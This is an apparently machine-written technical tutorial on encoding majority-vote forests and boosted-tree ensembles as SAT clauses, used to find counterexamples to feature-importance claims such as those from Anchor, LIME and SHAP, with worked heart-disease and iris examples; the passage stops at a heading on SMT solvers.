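# Using SAT solvers to find counterexamples and check feature importance claims in tree ensembles

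## Tree ensembles, claims about features, and SAT solvers

A tree ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Tree ensembles are commonly used on tabular data, such as patient or loan records, where each column is a feature, or input variable. Users often want to know which features decided a particular prediction, and the popular tools for this run the classifier on sampled inputs and summarise the results. Another option is a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A trained tree ensemble is a fixed collection of if-then rules, so it can be encoded as such conditions. A user can fix some features of an input, leave the others free, and have the solver search for an input with a different prediction. Any such input is a counterexample to the claim that the fixed features determine the prediction. If the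 solver proves that none exists, the claim holds for every input the encoding allows.

### Decision trees and forests

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. Each internal node tests one feature (for example, whether weight is above 75), and each outcome leads either to another internal node or to a leaf, which is labeled with a class. Each path from the root to a leaf is therefore an if-then rule, and every input follows exactly one path.

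A random forest is a collection of such trees in which each tree casts one vote and the class with the most votes wins. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes the standard method. For each tree, the algorithm draws a new sample from the training data, with replacement, which leaves out about a third of the examples. At each node, it considers only a small random group of features for the test. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel in the vote. On a letter recognition data set, Breiman's individual trees misclassified about 20% of cases and the forest 3.5%. On diabetes data, the error fell less, from 33% to 24%.

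Boosting algorithms grow trees one after another, fitting each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In the boosted trees considered here, each leaf holds a number rather than a class. The classifier adds up the numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

Combining many trees lowers the error but makes the classifier harder to read. With a single tree, a reader can follow an input's path and see which tests it met. In a forest, the input takes a separate path through every tree, and the prediction depends on how the votes add up.

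### The heart disease forest

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives an example of a forest small enough to check by hand. The forest has three trees and predicts whether a patient has heart disease, Yes or No, from four features: blocked arteries, good blood circulation and chest pain, each 1 or 0, and weight, a number. The patient to classify has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70, written as (1, 0, 1, 70).

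| Tree | When it votes Yes | Vote for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arteries are blocked and there is chest pain | Yes |
| 2 | Circulation is not good and weight is above 75 | No |
| 3 | Circulation is good and arteries are blocked, or circulation is not good and there is chest pain | Yes |

The forest predicts Yes by two votes to one. The patient's feature values and this prediction together form an instance. For weight, the trees test only whether it exceeds 75, so the feature space (the set of all possible combinations of feature values) reduces to 16 cases. The forest predicts Yes in five of them.

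### Forms of importance claim

An importance claim is a statement that certain features do or do not determine a prediction, or that some matter more than others. The most direct kind is that a particular set of features determines the prediction. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method, Anchor, that produces claims of this form. For example, Anchor produced the rule that a FICO score (an American credit score) of 649 or less means a bad loan, from an ensemble of 400 boosted trees trained on loan data. A rule counts as an anchor if the classifier gives the same prediction on at least 95% of the inputs that satisfy it, weighted by how likely the sampling procedure is to draw them. For tabular data, the procedure holds the rule's conditions fixed and fills in the rest from a validation data set. Anchor estimates the percentage from a limited number of draws, so even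 the 95% holds only with high probability. The paper describes the prediction as "(almost) always" the same, but readers can easily miss the "almost".

Other tools give each feature a score for one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates variations of the input, records the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with variations closer to the original counting more. The linear model's weights are the scores. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts flu, and LIME shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME needs no access to the classifier's internals. With 5,000 samples, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees.

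SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its scores from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features. Write *v(S)* for the classifier's average output when only the features in the set *S* are known, and *F* for the set of all features. The score of feature *i* is then

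$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

which is the change that learning feature *i* makes to the average output, itself averaged over every order in which one could learn the features. The scores and the baseline (the average output with nothing known) add up exactly to the output for the instance. For the heart disease patient, count Yes as 1 and No as 0 and treat the 16 cases as equally likely. The baseline is 5/16, or 0.31, and the formula gives chest pain 0.40, blocked arteries 0.32, circulation 0.03 and weight −0.06, for a total of 1. An exact calculation soon becomes expensive, because each extra feature doubles the number of sets *S*. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values, in their general-purpose version from samples of the classifier's behaviour and usually on the assumption that the features are independent.

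Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, classes Anchor as feature selection and LIME and SHAP as feature attribution. The claim that a selected set of features determines the prediction can be checked, because it is either true or false of a given classifier. An attribution score of 0.32 can be checked only after someone specifies what it implies about the classifier's behaviour, for example that the features with the highest scores are enough to determine the prediction.

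Some claims are about the whole model. Breiman's paper proposed scores for how much each variable matters to a forest overall, and people also make such claims informally. One Anchor rule for a classifier that predicts rearrest after prison listed "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married" and a crime not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded from rules like this one that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions. They had pointed out when they introduced LIME that a feature can be important globally but not near a given input, and vice versa.

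### What sampling can settle

Suppose someone claims that poor circulation and chest pain are enough to guarantee the heart disease patient's prediction of Yes. With those two features fixed, blocked arteries and weight can still vary, which leaves four cases. The prediction is Yes in three of them. In the fourth, the patient has clear arteries and weighs 75 or less. Only Tree 3 still votes Yes in that case, so the prediction is No, and a patient such as (0, 0, 1, 70) is a counterexample that refutes the claim.

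A sampling method finds the counterexample only if it draws a patient of that kind. If such patients make up 5% or less of the sample, the rule "poor circulation and chest pain" meets Anchor's 95% standard. If none are drawn, the sample contains no sign of a problem. The counterexample refutes the claim that the features guarantee the prediction, but it does not contradict Anchor's rule, because a 95% standard allows for exceptions.

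Finding no counterexamples in a larger sample still does not prove that none exist. Izza and Marques-Silva tested their method on data sets with 4 to 64 features. Even if each of 64 features had only two possible values, there would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 500 years to check them all. If a tester draws 10,000 of these inputs uniformly at random and finds no exception to a claim, the tester can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.03% of the inputs, but that could still be some 5 × 10¹⁵ exceptions. Sampling from real data instead makes the result more relevant to ordinary cases, but rare combinations of feature values are even less likely to be tested.

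Proof has to come from the structure of the trees. Take the claim that the heart disease forest never predicts Yes for a patient without chest pain. Without chest pain, Tree 1 votes No, Tree 2 can vote Yes only if circulation is not good, and Tree 3 can vote Yes only if circulation is good. So at most one tree votes Yes, which proves the claim for every possible patient without testing any of them. A SAT solver does this kind of reasoning mechanically, on forests far too large for a person to work through.

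### Clauses and solvers

SAT is short for the Boolean satisfiability problem. A Boolean variable is either true or false. A clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, such as (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A SAT formula is a set of clauses that must all hold, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause true. For example, the formula with clauses (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), (x₂ ∨ x₃) and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) is satisfied when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false. If we add the clause (¬x₂), the formula is still satisfiable, but only with x₁ and x₂ false and x₃ true. If we also add (x₁), no assignment works and the formula is unsatisfiable.

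Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) explains in detail. The solver picks a variable and guesses its value, then works out what follows, a step called propagation. If every member of a clause but one is false, the last one must be true, and setting it may force values in other clauses. Suppose the formula contains (¬q ∨ ¬r), (p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬s) and (r ∨ s), part of one of the chapter's examples with the variables renamed, and the solver has guessed p false and then q true. The first clause forces r to be false, the second forces s to be false, and the third clause fails. The solver traces the conflict to its causes and learns a new clause, (p ∨ ¬q), which rules out the combination that led to it. It then takes back the guess about q, and because p is still false, the new clause makes q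 false. A learned clause follows logically from the existing clauses, so adding it cannot change whether the formula is satisfiable. The search ends when every variable has a value and no clause fails, or when the solver reaches a conflict that doesn't depend on any guess, in which case the formula is unsatisfiable.

For a question about a classifier, the clauses describe the trees, hold the fixed features at the instance's values, and require a different prediction. A satisfying assignment gives a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier on that input. If the clauses are unsatisfiable, no counterexample exists.

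SAT is NP-complete, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in polynomial time, which would keep running times manageable as formulas grow. In practice, solvers do far better than this suggests. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around 2000 that improved practical solving by orders of magnitude, with steady progress since. Only experiments can show whether the formulas that come from tree ensembles are among the manageable ones.

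### Where the method comes from

Two groups arrived at the underlying idea separately. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, looked for the smallest set of features that, once fixed, lets all the others change without affecting the decision. They called this set a prime-implicant explanation, after a term from Boolean logic. One of their examples is a classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no features. An applicant with work experience and good grades is admitted whether or not they passed the entrance exam or had applied before. The estimated probability of admission is more than 0.90 in all four cases, above the cutoff of 0.5. Neither work experience nor good grades is enough without the other.

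Shih and colleagues compiled the whole classifier into a decision diagram instead of using a SAT solver. A decision diagram is a compact graph of the classifier's decisions that makes many questions easy to answer. But the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features, and they proved that building one is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, which are among the simplest.

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018, published at a conference in early 2019) write the classifier as a set of constraints instead of compiling it, and call a solver only when there is a question to answer. "Abduction" is reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, and the assumptions are the feature values that guarantee it. The approach works for any classifier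 that can be expressed in a solver's language, and the paper's experiments used neural networks. Marques-Silva notes that the two definitions are equivalent and that "abductive explanation" has become the more common term.

SAT-based checks require the trained model itself, because it has to be encoded for the solver. LIME, Anchor and general-purpose SHAP need only its predictions on the inputs they send. Tree ensembles are fairly natural to encode because the trees are already rules, though combining their outputs is harder. Earlier encodings of boosted trees relied on solvers that handle arithmetic. Izza and Marques-Silva showed that a majority-vote forest can be encoded with clauses alone, because its only calculation is counting votes.

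## Writing a majority-vote forest as logical clauses

The formula for a majority-vote forest has to describe which inputs are possible, how each tree votes on them, and which class wins. Izza and Marques-Silva published the encoding in 2021. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) restated it and handled numerical features more simply. The heart disease forest has only two classes and one numerical test, so it does not use every part of the encoding. A second small forest, from the 2026 paper, illustrates the missing parts. Its three trees classify iris flowers as Setosa (class 1), Versicolor (class 2) or Virginica (class 3) from four measurements.

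| Tree | Votes Setosa | Votes Versicolor | Votes Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sepal length ≤ 5.55 and sepal width > 2.75 | Sepal length ≤ 5.55 and sepal width ≤ 2.75, or sepal length > 5.55 and petal width ≤ 1.55 | Sepal length > 5.55 and petal width > 1.55 |
| 2 | Petal width ≤ 0.75 | Petal width > 0.75 and petal length ≤ 4.75 | Petal width > 0.75 and petal length > 4.75 |
| 3 | Petal width ≤ 0.75 | Petal width > 0.75 but ≤ 1.65 | Petal width > 1.65 |

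### From measurements to intervals

A tree only compares a measurement with thresholds, so the clauses don't need to represent an exact value such as 1.4, which a Boolean variable cannot hold. The first step is to collect and sort every threshold the forest uses for a feature. For petal width these are 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65, which divide the range into four intervals: up to 0.75, from there to 1.55, from there to 1.65, and above 1.65. In general, *k* thresholds give *k* + 1 intervals.

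Choosing one interval for each feature defines a box, which contains the inputs whose values all lie in those intervals. The forest makes the same prediction for every input in a box. Every threshold in the trees is a cutting point, so any two inputs in the same box get the same result on every test. They therefore follow the same path through every tree and collect the same votes. The iris forest has one threshold for each feature except petal width, which has three, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 boxes. A statement that holds for all 32 holds for every possible set of measurements. This is exact as long as the intervals treat values equal to a threshold as the trees do. A test of the form "≤ 0.75" puts the value 0.75 in the lower interval, while "< 0.75" puts it in the upper one.

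Fixing the heart disease patient's weight at 70 has the same effect as requiring it to be 75 or less, because the forest handles all weights in that range identically. For the same reason, the solver's counterexamples give an interval for each numerical feature, and the user can pick any value in it.

There are usually still far too many boxes to check one by one. The intervals let us write the problem as clauses, but the solver still has to search through the possibilities.

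### Clauses for the features

Each threshold gets a Boolean variable. For petal width, let u₁, u₂ and u₃ mean "at most 0.75", "at most 1.55" and "at most 1.65". The solver knows nothing about numbers, so nothing yet prevents it from making u₂ true and u₃ false, which would describe a petal no wider than 1.55 but wider than 1.65. Tree 1 could then vote Versicolor and Tree 3 Virginica on the strength of a width that cannot exist. Ordering clauses rule this out. Anything at most 0.75 is also at most 1.55, and so on up, which gives

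(¬u₁ ∨ u₂) and (¬u₂ ∨ u₃).

Only four of the eight ways to set the three variables satisfy both clauses, and these four correspond to the four intervals. A feature with *k* thresholds needs *k* − 1 such clauses. They encode only the order of the thresholds, so the values 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65 do not appear in the formula.

Izza and colleagues also give each interval its own variable, so that a single variable can fix a feature to an interval. The variable for the interval from 0.75 to 1.55, say v₂, must be true exactly when u₁ is false and u₂ is true. The clauses (¬v₂ ∨ ¬u₁), (¬v₂ ∨ u₂) and (v₂ ∨ u₁ ∨ ¬u₂) express this. A feature with a single threshold, like weight in the heart disease forest, has two intervals, and one variable can represent both.

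The 2021 version started from the intervals instead. It defined each test as an "or" of the intervals that pass it, so "wider than 0.75" became "in interval 2, 3 or 4". These definitions get long when there are many thresholds. Izza and Marques-Silva shortened them by defining each test in terms of the test at the next higher threshold. For example, a petal is wider than 0.75 if it is in interval 2 or wider than 1.55. Each definition then stays the same small size however many intervals there are, and the solver's propagation also improves.

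A binary feature, such as chest pain, needs one variable and no extra clauses. A categorical feature needs one variable for each value and a condition that exactly one of them is true. For a blood type of A, B, AB or O, one clause requires at least one (A ∨ B ∨ AB ∨ O), and six clauses such as (¬A ∨ ¬B) forbid each pair. If a tree tests whether the blood type is A or AB, another variable represents that test and is true exactly when A or AB is true. Many users convert categories into separate yes-or-no columns before training. The forest then treats the columns as unrelated, so the formula still needs the exactly-one condition. Without it, the solver could return a patient with two blood types or none. Izza and Marques-Silva's experiments had no categorical features because the software library they used to train the forests did not support them.

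Forbidding every pair of *n* values takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 clauses, or 4,950 for 100 values. Extra variables greatly reduce this number. In *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026) found an encoding with 2*n* + 2√(2*n*) clauses plus a smaller term, and proved that every encoding needs at least 2*n* + √(*n* + 1) − 2 clauses when *n* ≥ 8. They note that solvers run much faster on linear-size encodings like this than on the pairwise one.

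### One vote per tree

Write l(t, c) for the variable "tree *t* votes for class *c*". Each path's if-then rule becomes an implication, from the tests along the path to a vote for the leaf's class. In the iris forest, Tree 2 votes Virginica if the petal width is above 0.75 and the petal length is above 4.75. With q for "petal length at most 4.75", the implication is (¬u₁ ∧ ¬q) → l(2, 3). An implication from several conditions is the same as a single clause with each condition negated, in this case

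(u₁ ∨ q ∨ l(2, 3)).

So every leaf produces one clause, whose length is the number of tests on the path plus one.

These path clauses force each tree to cast its correct vote, but they don't stop it from casting others as well. The solver could therefore make another class win by setting all of that class's vote variables to true. To prevent this, each tree also needs a condition that exactly one of its vote variables is true. Because the path clauses already make the correct one true, this condition makes the others false.

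*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly larger variant, in which every path has its own variable that is true if and only if all the path's tests hold. A path with *d* tests then takes *d* + 1 clauses instead of one, but the path variables identify which leaf the input reaches. This information is necessary when leaves carry weights and not just classes.

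Forests with binary features and two classes, 0 and 1, also have a more compact form. In *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration*, Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022) describe a tree only by the paths that lead to class 0. The tree votes 1 exactly when the input follows none of them. Tree 1 of the heart disease forest has two paths to No, one for clear arteries and one for blocked arteries without chest pain. If a stands for blocked arteries and c for chest pain, negating these paths gives the clauses (a) and (¬a ∨ c), and the tree votes Yes when both hold. A single variable per tree records whether all of its clauses hold.

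### Counting with clauses

The vote requires a cardinality constraint, which is a condition on how many of a group of Boolean variables are true. For example, at least two of N₁, N₂ and N₃ are true exactly when every pair contains a true one, so the clauses are (N₁ ∨ N₂), (N₁ ∨ N₃) and (N₂ ∨ N₃). In general, at least *r* of *n* variables are true exactly when every group of *n* − *r* + 1 contains a true one. The number of clauses soon becomes unmanageable. Requiring at least 50 votes from 100 trees would take one clause for every group of 51 trees, or about 10²⁹ clauses.

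A sorting circuit can enforce the vote threshold. It takes *n* bits and rearranges them so that all the ones come first. Its *r*-th output is then 1 exactly when at least *r* of the inputs are 1. To require at least *r* votes, we can describe the circuit in clauses and add one more clause that forces the *r*-th output to be true.

The circuit consists of comparators, each of which puts two bits in order. As *CNF Encodings of Cardinality Constraints Based on Comparator Networks* (2019) explains, the upper output is the maximum of the two bits and the lower output the minimum. With inputs a and b and outputs h (high) and l (low), this means that h is a ∨ b and l is a ∧ b. A complete description takes six clauses, the number that *Smaller Selection Networks for Cardinality Constraints Encoding* (2015) gives:

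- from inputs to outputs: (¬a ∨ h), (¬b ∨ h), (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ l)
- from outputs to inputs: (¬h ∨ a ∨ b), (¬l ∨ a), (¬l ∨ b)

For an "at least" constraint, each comparator needs only the three clauses from outputs to inputs. *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver* (2018) credits this simplification to Abío and coworkers. The extra clause requires a certain output to be true, and the comparator clauses then force enough of the inputs to be true. An output may be false when it could have been true, but this does not affect the constraint. An "at most" constraint works in reverse and needs only the clauses from inputs to outputs.

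Larger circuits sort each half of the bits and then merge the halves. To merge two sorted pairs (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), one comparator takes a₁ and b₁ and another takes a₂ and b₂. The high output for a₁ and b₁ is the largest of the four bits, and the low output for a₂ and b₂ is the smallest. A third comparator puts the remaining two in order. Sorting four bits therefore takes five comparators, two for the pairs and three for the merge. To merge longer lists in the same way, the circuit merges the odd-numbered positions and the even-numbered positions separately, then compares neighbours. For 100 trees, the usual construction adds 28 inputs that are always false to reach 128, a power of two. It then needs 1,471 comparators, or 4,413 clauses at three per comparator.

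A constraint with a limit of *k* needs only the start of the sorted list. *Cardinality Networks and their Applications* (Asín, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues) therefore leaves out the parts of the circuit that only affect later outputs. The number of clauses in the resulting cardinality network grows with *n* log² *k* instead of *n* log² *n*. Izza and Marques-Silva use these networks for all their counting. A majority vote saves few clauses this way, though, because its limit is about half of *n*. With 100 trees, for example, requiring at least 50 votes for a class means allowing at most 50 against it. For that limit, the construction sorts two blocks of 64 and trims only the final merge.

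A majority-vote constraint propagates well. Asín and colleagues prove that as soon as *k* variables are true under an "at most *k*" constraint, propagation makes all the others false. In a forest where a rival class needs 50 of 100 votes, once 50 trees have voted against it, the solver immediately infers that every other tree must vote for it. The solver can then work back through the path clauses to the feature values that those votes require.

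An encoding by Sinz can use fewer clauses than cardinality networks. According to Krapivin and colleagues, it has the fewest of any known encoding when the limit is a large share of *n*, with 7*n* − 3⌊log *n*⌋ − 6 clauses, or 676 for 100 trees. But it lacks the propagation guarantee, which researchers have generally thought essential for speed. Krapivin and colleagues question that view because one of their own encodings also lacks the guarantee and still did well on some benchmarks. They add that the fastest choice depends on the solver and on the rest of the formula.

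### When another class wins

Suppose the forest predicts class *j* for the instance. To describe a counterexample, the formula only has to require that some class beats *j*. It doesn't have to identify the overall winner, because if class *k* beats *j* and a third class beats both, the prediction is still not *j*.

What counts as beating depends on ties. Izza and Marques-Silva give a tie to the lowest-numbered class. A rival with a lower number than *j* therefore needs at least as many votes as *j*, and a rival with a higher number needs more. Both conditions compare two counts, whereas a cardinality constraint compares one count with a fixed number. The way round this is to count the trees that do *not* vote for *j*. With *n* trees, the votes for *j* are *n* minus that number. Substituting this and moving it to the other side gives

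$$\text{lower-numbered rival } k<j:\quad \sum_{t=1}^{n} l(t,k)+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\neg l(t,j)\;\ge\; n$$

$$\text{higher-numbered rival } k>j:\quad \sum_{t=1}^{n} l(t,k)+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\neg l(t,j)\;\ge\; n+1$$

where each true term counts as 1. Each line is now a cardinality constraint on 2*n* terms.

The iris forest shows why the two bounds differ. A flower with sepal length 5.0, sepal width 3.5, petal length 5.0 and petal width 1.0 gets one vote for each class: Setosa from Tree 1, Virginica from Tree 2 and Versicolor from Tree 3. The tie goes to Setosa. If the instance's prediction is also Setosa, Versicolor's one vote plus the two trees that do not vote for Setosa give a total of 3. Versicolor needs 4 because it is a higher-numbered rival, so the formula correctly rejects the flower as a counterexample. If the instance's prediction were Versicolor, the rival Setosa would also have a total of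 3, but the flower would be a counterexample because a lower-numbered rival needs only 3.

With two classes the conditions are simpler, because if the rival has *r* votes, the predicted class has *n* − *r*. A lower-numbered rival wins when *r* ≥ *n* − *r*, so it needs at least ⌈*n*/2⌉ votes (half of *n*, rounded up). A higher-numbered rival wins when *r* > *n* − *r*, so it needs at least ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1 (half of *n*, rounded down, plus one). For 100 trees the thresholds are 50 and 51. For three trees both are 2, because an odd number of votes cannot tie between two classes.

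Izza and colleagues give ⌊*n*/2⌋ as the threshold for the lower-numbered rival. This is correct when *n* is even, but with three trees the threshold is 1, so a class with one vote would beat a class with two. The heart disease patient already has one vote for No, so a solver using this threshold would return the patient's own record as a counterexample to the forest's prediction for that patient.

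The rule for breaking ties is a convention, and the formula has to follow the one the classifier uses. Boumazouza and colleagues, for example, usually set the threshold for class 1 at half the number of trees, so a tie goes to class 1.

With *K* classes, there are *K* − 1 possible rivals, and the direct approach is to build a separate counter for each and require that at least one of them reach its bound. Izza and Marques-Silva get by with two counters, one for all the lower-numbered rivals and one for all the higher-numbered ones. Each counter works on a set of placeholder votes z₁, …, zₙ instead of a particular class's votes. For each rival *k* there is a selector variable pₖ, and for each tree *t* the clauses

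(¬pₖ ∨ ¬z_t ∨ l(t, k)) and (¬pₖ ∨ z_t ∨ ¬l(t, k))

make the placeholder vote equal to the tree's vote for *k* whenever pₖ is true. The solver is free to choose the selector, and so picks the rival that the counter compares with *j*.

Both counters must reach their bounds, but a counterexample needs only one class to beat *j*, so each counter also has a dummy rival that receives a vote from every tree. A dummy can fail to beat *j* only if every tree votes for *j*, and then no real rival could win either. Exactly one selector must be true for each counter, and one more clause forbids choosing both dummies, so at least one real class has to beat *j*.

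One of Izza and Marques-Silva's test forests had 100 trees and 26 classes, one for each letter of the alphabet. A sorting circuit for the 200 terms of one comparison takes about 11,500 clauses, so 25 separate counters would take about 288,000 clauses. Two counters take about 23,000 clauses, and the selectors add some 5,000 short ones.

Izza and colleagues describe another way to compare the counts, by sorting the rival's votes and the predicted class's votes separately. Each sorted list starts with as many ones as the class has votes, so it is a count in unary notation. A chain of small definitions compares the two lists position by position and records which has more ones.

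### The heart disease forest in full

The heart disease forest needs ten variables. Four describe the patient: a for blocked arteries, g for good circulation, c for chest pain and w for a weight above 75. The other six represent the trees' votes, Y₁ to Y₃ for Yes and N₁ to N₃ for No. The forest predicts Yes for the patient, so a counterexample needs at least two votes for No.

| Part of the formula | Clauses |
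|---|---|
| Tree 1 | (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ Y₁), (¬a ∨ c ∨ N₁), (a ∨ N₁) |
| Tree 2 | (¬g ∨ N₂), (g ∨ ¬w ∨ Y₂), (g ∨ w ∨ N₂) |
| Tree 3 | (¬g ∨ ¬a ∨ Y₃), (¬g ∨ a ∨ N₃), (g ∨ ¬c ∨ Y₃), (g ∨ c ∨ N₃) |
| At least one vote per tree | (Y₁ ∨ N₁), (Y₂ ∨ N₂), (Y₃ ∨ N₃) |
| At most one vote per tree | (¬Y₁ ∨ ¬N₁), (¬Y₂ ∨ ¬N₂), (¬Y₃ ∨ ¬N₃) |
| At least two votes for No | (N₁ ∨ N₂), (N₁ ∨ N₃), (N₂ ∨ N₃) |

These 19 clauses describe every patient for whom the forest predicts No. Four more clauses, (a), (¬g), (c) and (¬w), set the features to this patient's values. The formula with all 23 clauses should be unsatisfiable, because the forest predicts Yes for this patient. Propagation alone confirms this. Tree 1 must vote Yes given a and c, so N₁ is false. Tree 3 must vote Yes given ¬g and c, so N₃ is false. These two values violate the clause (N₁ ∨ N₃).

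Removing the clauses (a) and (¬w) frees blocked arteries and weight. Tree 3 still votes Yes, so N₃ is false, and the other two trees must both vote No. Tree 1 can vote No for a patient with chest pain only if a is false, and tree 2 can vote No for a patient with poor circulation only if w is false. Every variable now has a value and every clause is satisfied, so the solver finds the earlier counterexample (0, 0, 1, 70) without guessing any values.

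Izza and Marques-Silva include the at-most-one clauses in their general definition but omit them when they list the constraints for this forest. Without these clauses, the solver could keep all four of the patient's values, set N₁, N₂ and N₃ to true alongside the correct Yes votes, and report a false counterexample.

### How the formula grows

The number of clauses for the trees grows with the number of leaves, since each leaf contributes one path. A binary tree has one fewer test than it has leaves, so the number of thresholds, and therefore the number of ordering and interval clauses for the features, is at most a constant multiple of the number of leaves in the forest. The number of counting clauses depends only on the number of trees and classes.

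A formula is therefore about as large as the forest it describes. Each additional level of depth can double the number of leaves in a tree, from 8 at depth 3 to 256 at depth 8 and more than a million at depth 20. A forest of 100 trees of depth 8 needs at most 25,600 path clauses, each with no more than nine terms. Izza and colleagues do not consider this growth a problem in practice, because the ensembles they study have depths of 3 to 8. Trees without a depth limit don't normally reach the maximum number of leaves, since each leaf must hold at least one training example, but 100 such trees trained on tens of thousands of examples can still have millions of leaves in total.

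## Boosted trees and forests that average probabilities

Random forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, average the trees' probabilities, and XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, adds up the trees' scores. Neither counts votes, so a proof about a vote count may not hold for these classifiers, and the formula has to compare weighted totals instead.

### When the average and the vote disagree

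In scikit-learn, each leaf stores the proportion of its training examples that belong to each class. According to scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods*, the forest averages these proportions over the trees instead of giving each tree one vote. Suppose two trees reach leaves that are 51% No and a third reaches a leaf that is 100% Yes. No wins the vote by two to one, but the average is 66% Yes.

Izza and colleagues give the leaf proportions for the iris forest. The flower that earlier received one vote for each class (sepal length 5.0, sepal width 3.5, petal length 5.0, petal width 1.0) now gets these numbers:

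| Tree | Vote | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setosa | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Virginica | 0 | 0.166 | 0.833 |
| 3 | Versicolor | 0 | 0.904 | 0.095 |
| Total | Tie, so Setosa | 1.000 | 1.070 | 0.928 |

Dividing the totals by three gives the averages and does not change their order, so scikit-learn's rule predicts Versicolor. A vote-counting formula would classify the flower as Setosa. Izza and Marques-Silva avoided this mismatch in their 2021 experiments by replacing scikit-learn's rule with a majority vote, so their results are about forests modified in this way. The two rules agree when every leaf contains a single class, but depth-limited trees like theirs usually have mixed leaves.

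XGBoost adds up scores instead of counting votes. By default, it grows one small tree per class in each round, and each tree adds a positive or negative number to its class's score. XGBoost can turn the scores into probabilities, but an encoding can omit this step because it doesn't change their order. The model also adds a constant, called the intercept, to the scores. An encoding can omit the intercept if it is the same for every class, since it then cancels when the scores are compared. But XGBoost's *3.1.3 Patch Release (Jan 08 2026)* (2026) notes that since version 3.1 a multi-class model stores a vector of intercepts, and these can differ between classes.

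### A boosted-tree model for irises

*Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) uses a small XGBoost model with two trees for each iris class. The 2026 paper reuses this model.

| Tree | Adds to | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setosa | Petal length < 2.45: 0.42762; otherwise −0.21853 |
| 4 | Setosa | Petal length < 2.45: 0.29522; otherwise −0.19674 |
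| 2 | Versicolor | Sepal width < 2.95: 0.36131 if petal width < 1.7, otherwise −0.18947. Sepal width ≥ 2.95: −0.21356 if petal length < 3, otherwise −0.03830 |
| 5 | Versicolor | Sepal width < 2.95: 0.27994 if petal length < 4.85, otherwise −0.11330. Sepal width ≥ 2.95: −0.18999 if petal length < 3, otherwise −0.02829 |
| 3 | Virginica | Petal length < 4.75: −0.21869. Otherwise 0.08182 if petal width < 1.7, and 0.42282 if not |
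| 6 | Virginica | Petal length < 4.75: −0.19776. Otherwise 0.08067 if petal width < 1.7, and 0.30170 if not |

The flower to classify has sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2. Setosa scores 0.72284, Versicolor −0.40355 and Virginica −0.41645, so the prediction is Setosa.

If only the petal length is fixed, at 1.4, then only Versicolor's score can change. Both Setosa trees test only petal length, so Setosa still scores 0.42762 + 0.29522 = 0.72284. Both Virginica trees put every flower with a petal length below 4.75 in a single leaf, so Virginica stays at −0.21869 − 0.19776 = −0.41645. Versicolor's highest leaf value in Tree 2 is 0.36131, which requires a sepal width below 2.95 and a petal width below 1.7. Its highest in Tree 5 is 0.27994, which requires a sepal width below 2.95 and a petal length condition that 1.4 meets. One flower can reach both leaves,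 so Versicolor's maximum is 0.64125. This is 0.08159 below Setosa's score, so petal length alone determines the prediction. The same holds for any petal length below 2.45.

A single flower can reach both of Versicolor's best leaves, so their total is attainable. If the leaves chosen from different trees require incompatible measurements, no input can reach their total. For example, when only a Versicolor flower's petal length is fixed, at 4.0, the lowest Versicolor leaf in Tree 2 is −0.18947, which needs a sepal width below 2.95, and the lowest in Tree 5 is −0.02829, which needs a sepal width of at least 2.95. These add up to −0.21776, but no combination of measurements brings the score below −0.06659. Versicolor wins with either figure here, but over hundreds of trees such gaps can add up until a sufficient set appears insufficient.

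*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) includes this kind of tree-by-tree check. It takes little computation and never wrongly declares a set sufficient, but a set can fail the check even when no counterexample exists. An exact answer requires running the solver on all the trees together.

### Real numbers in an SMT solver

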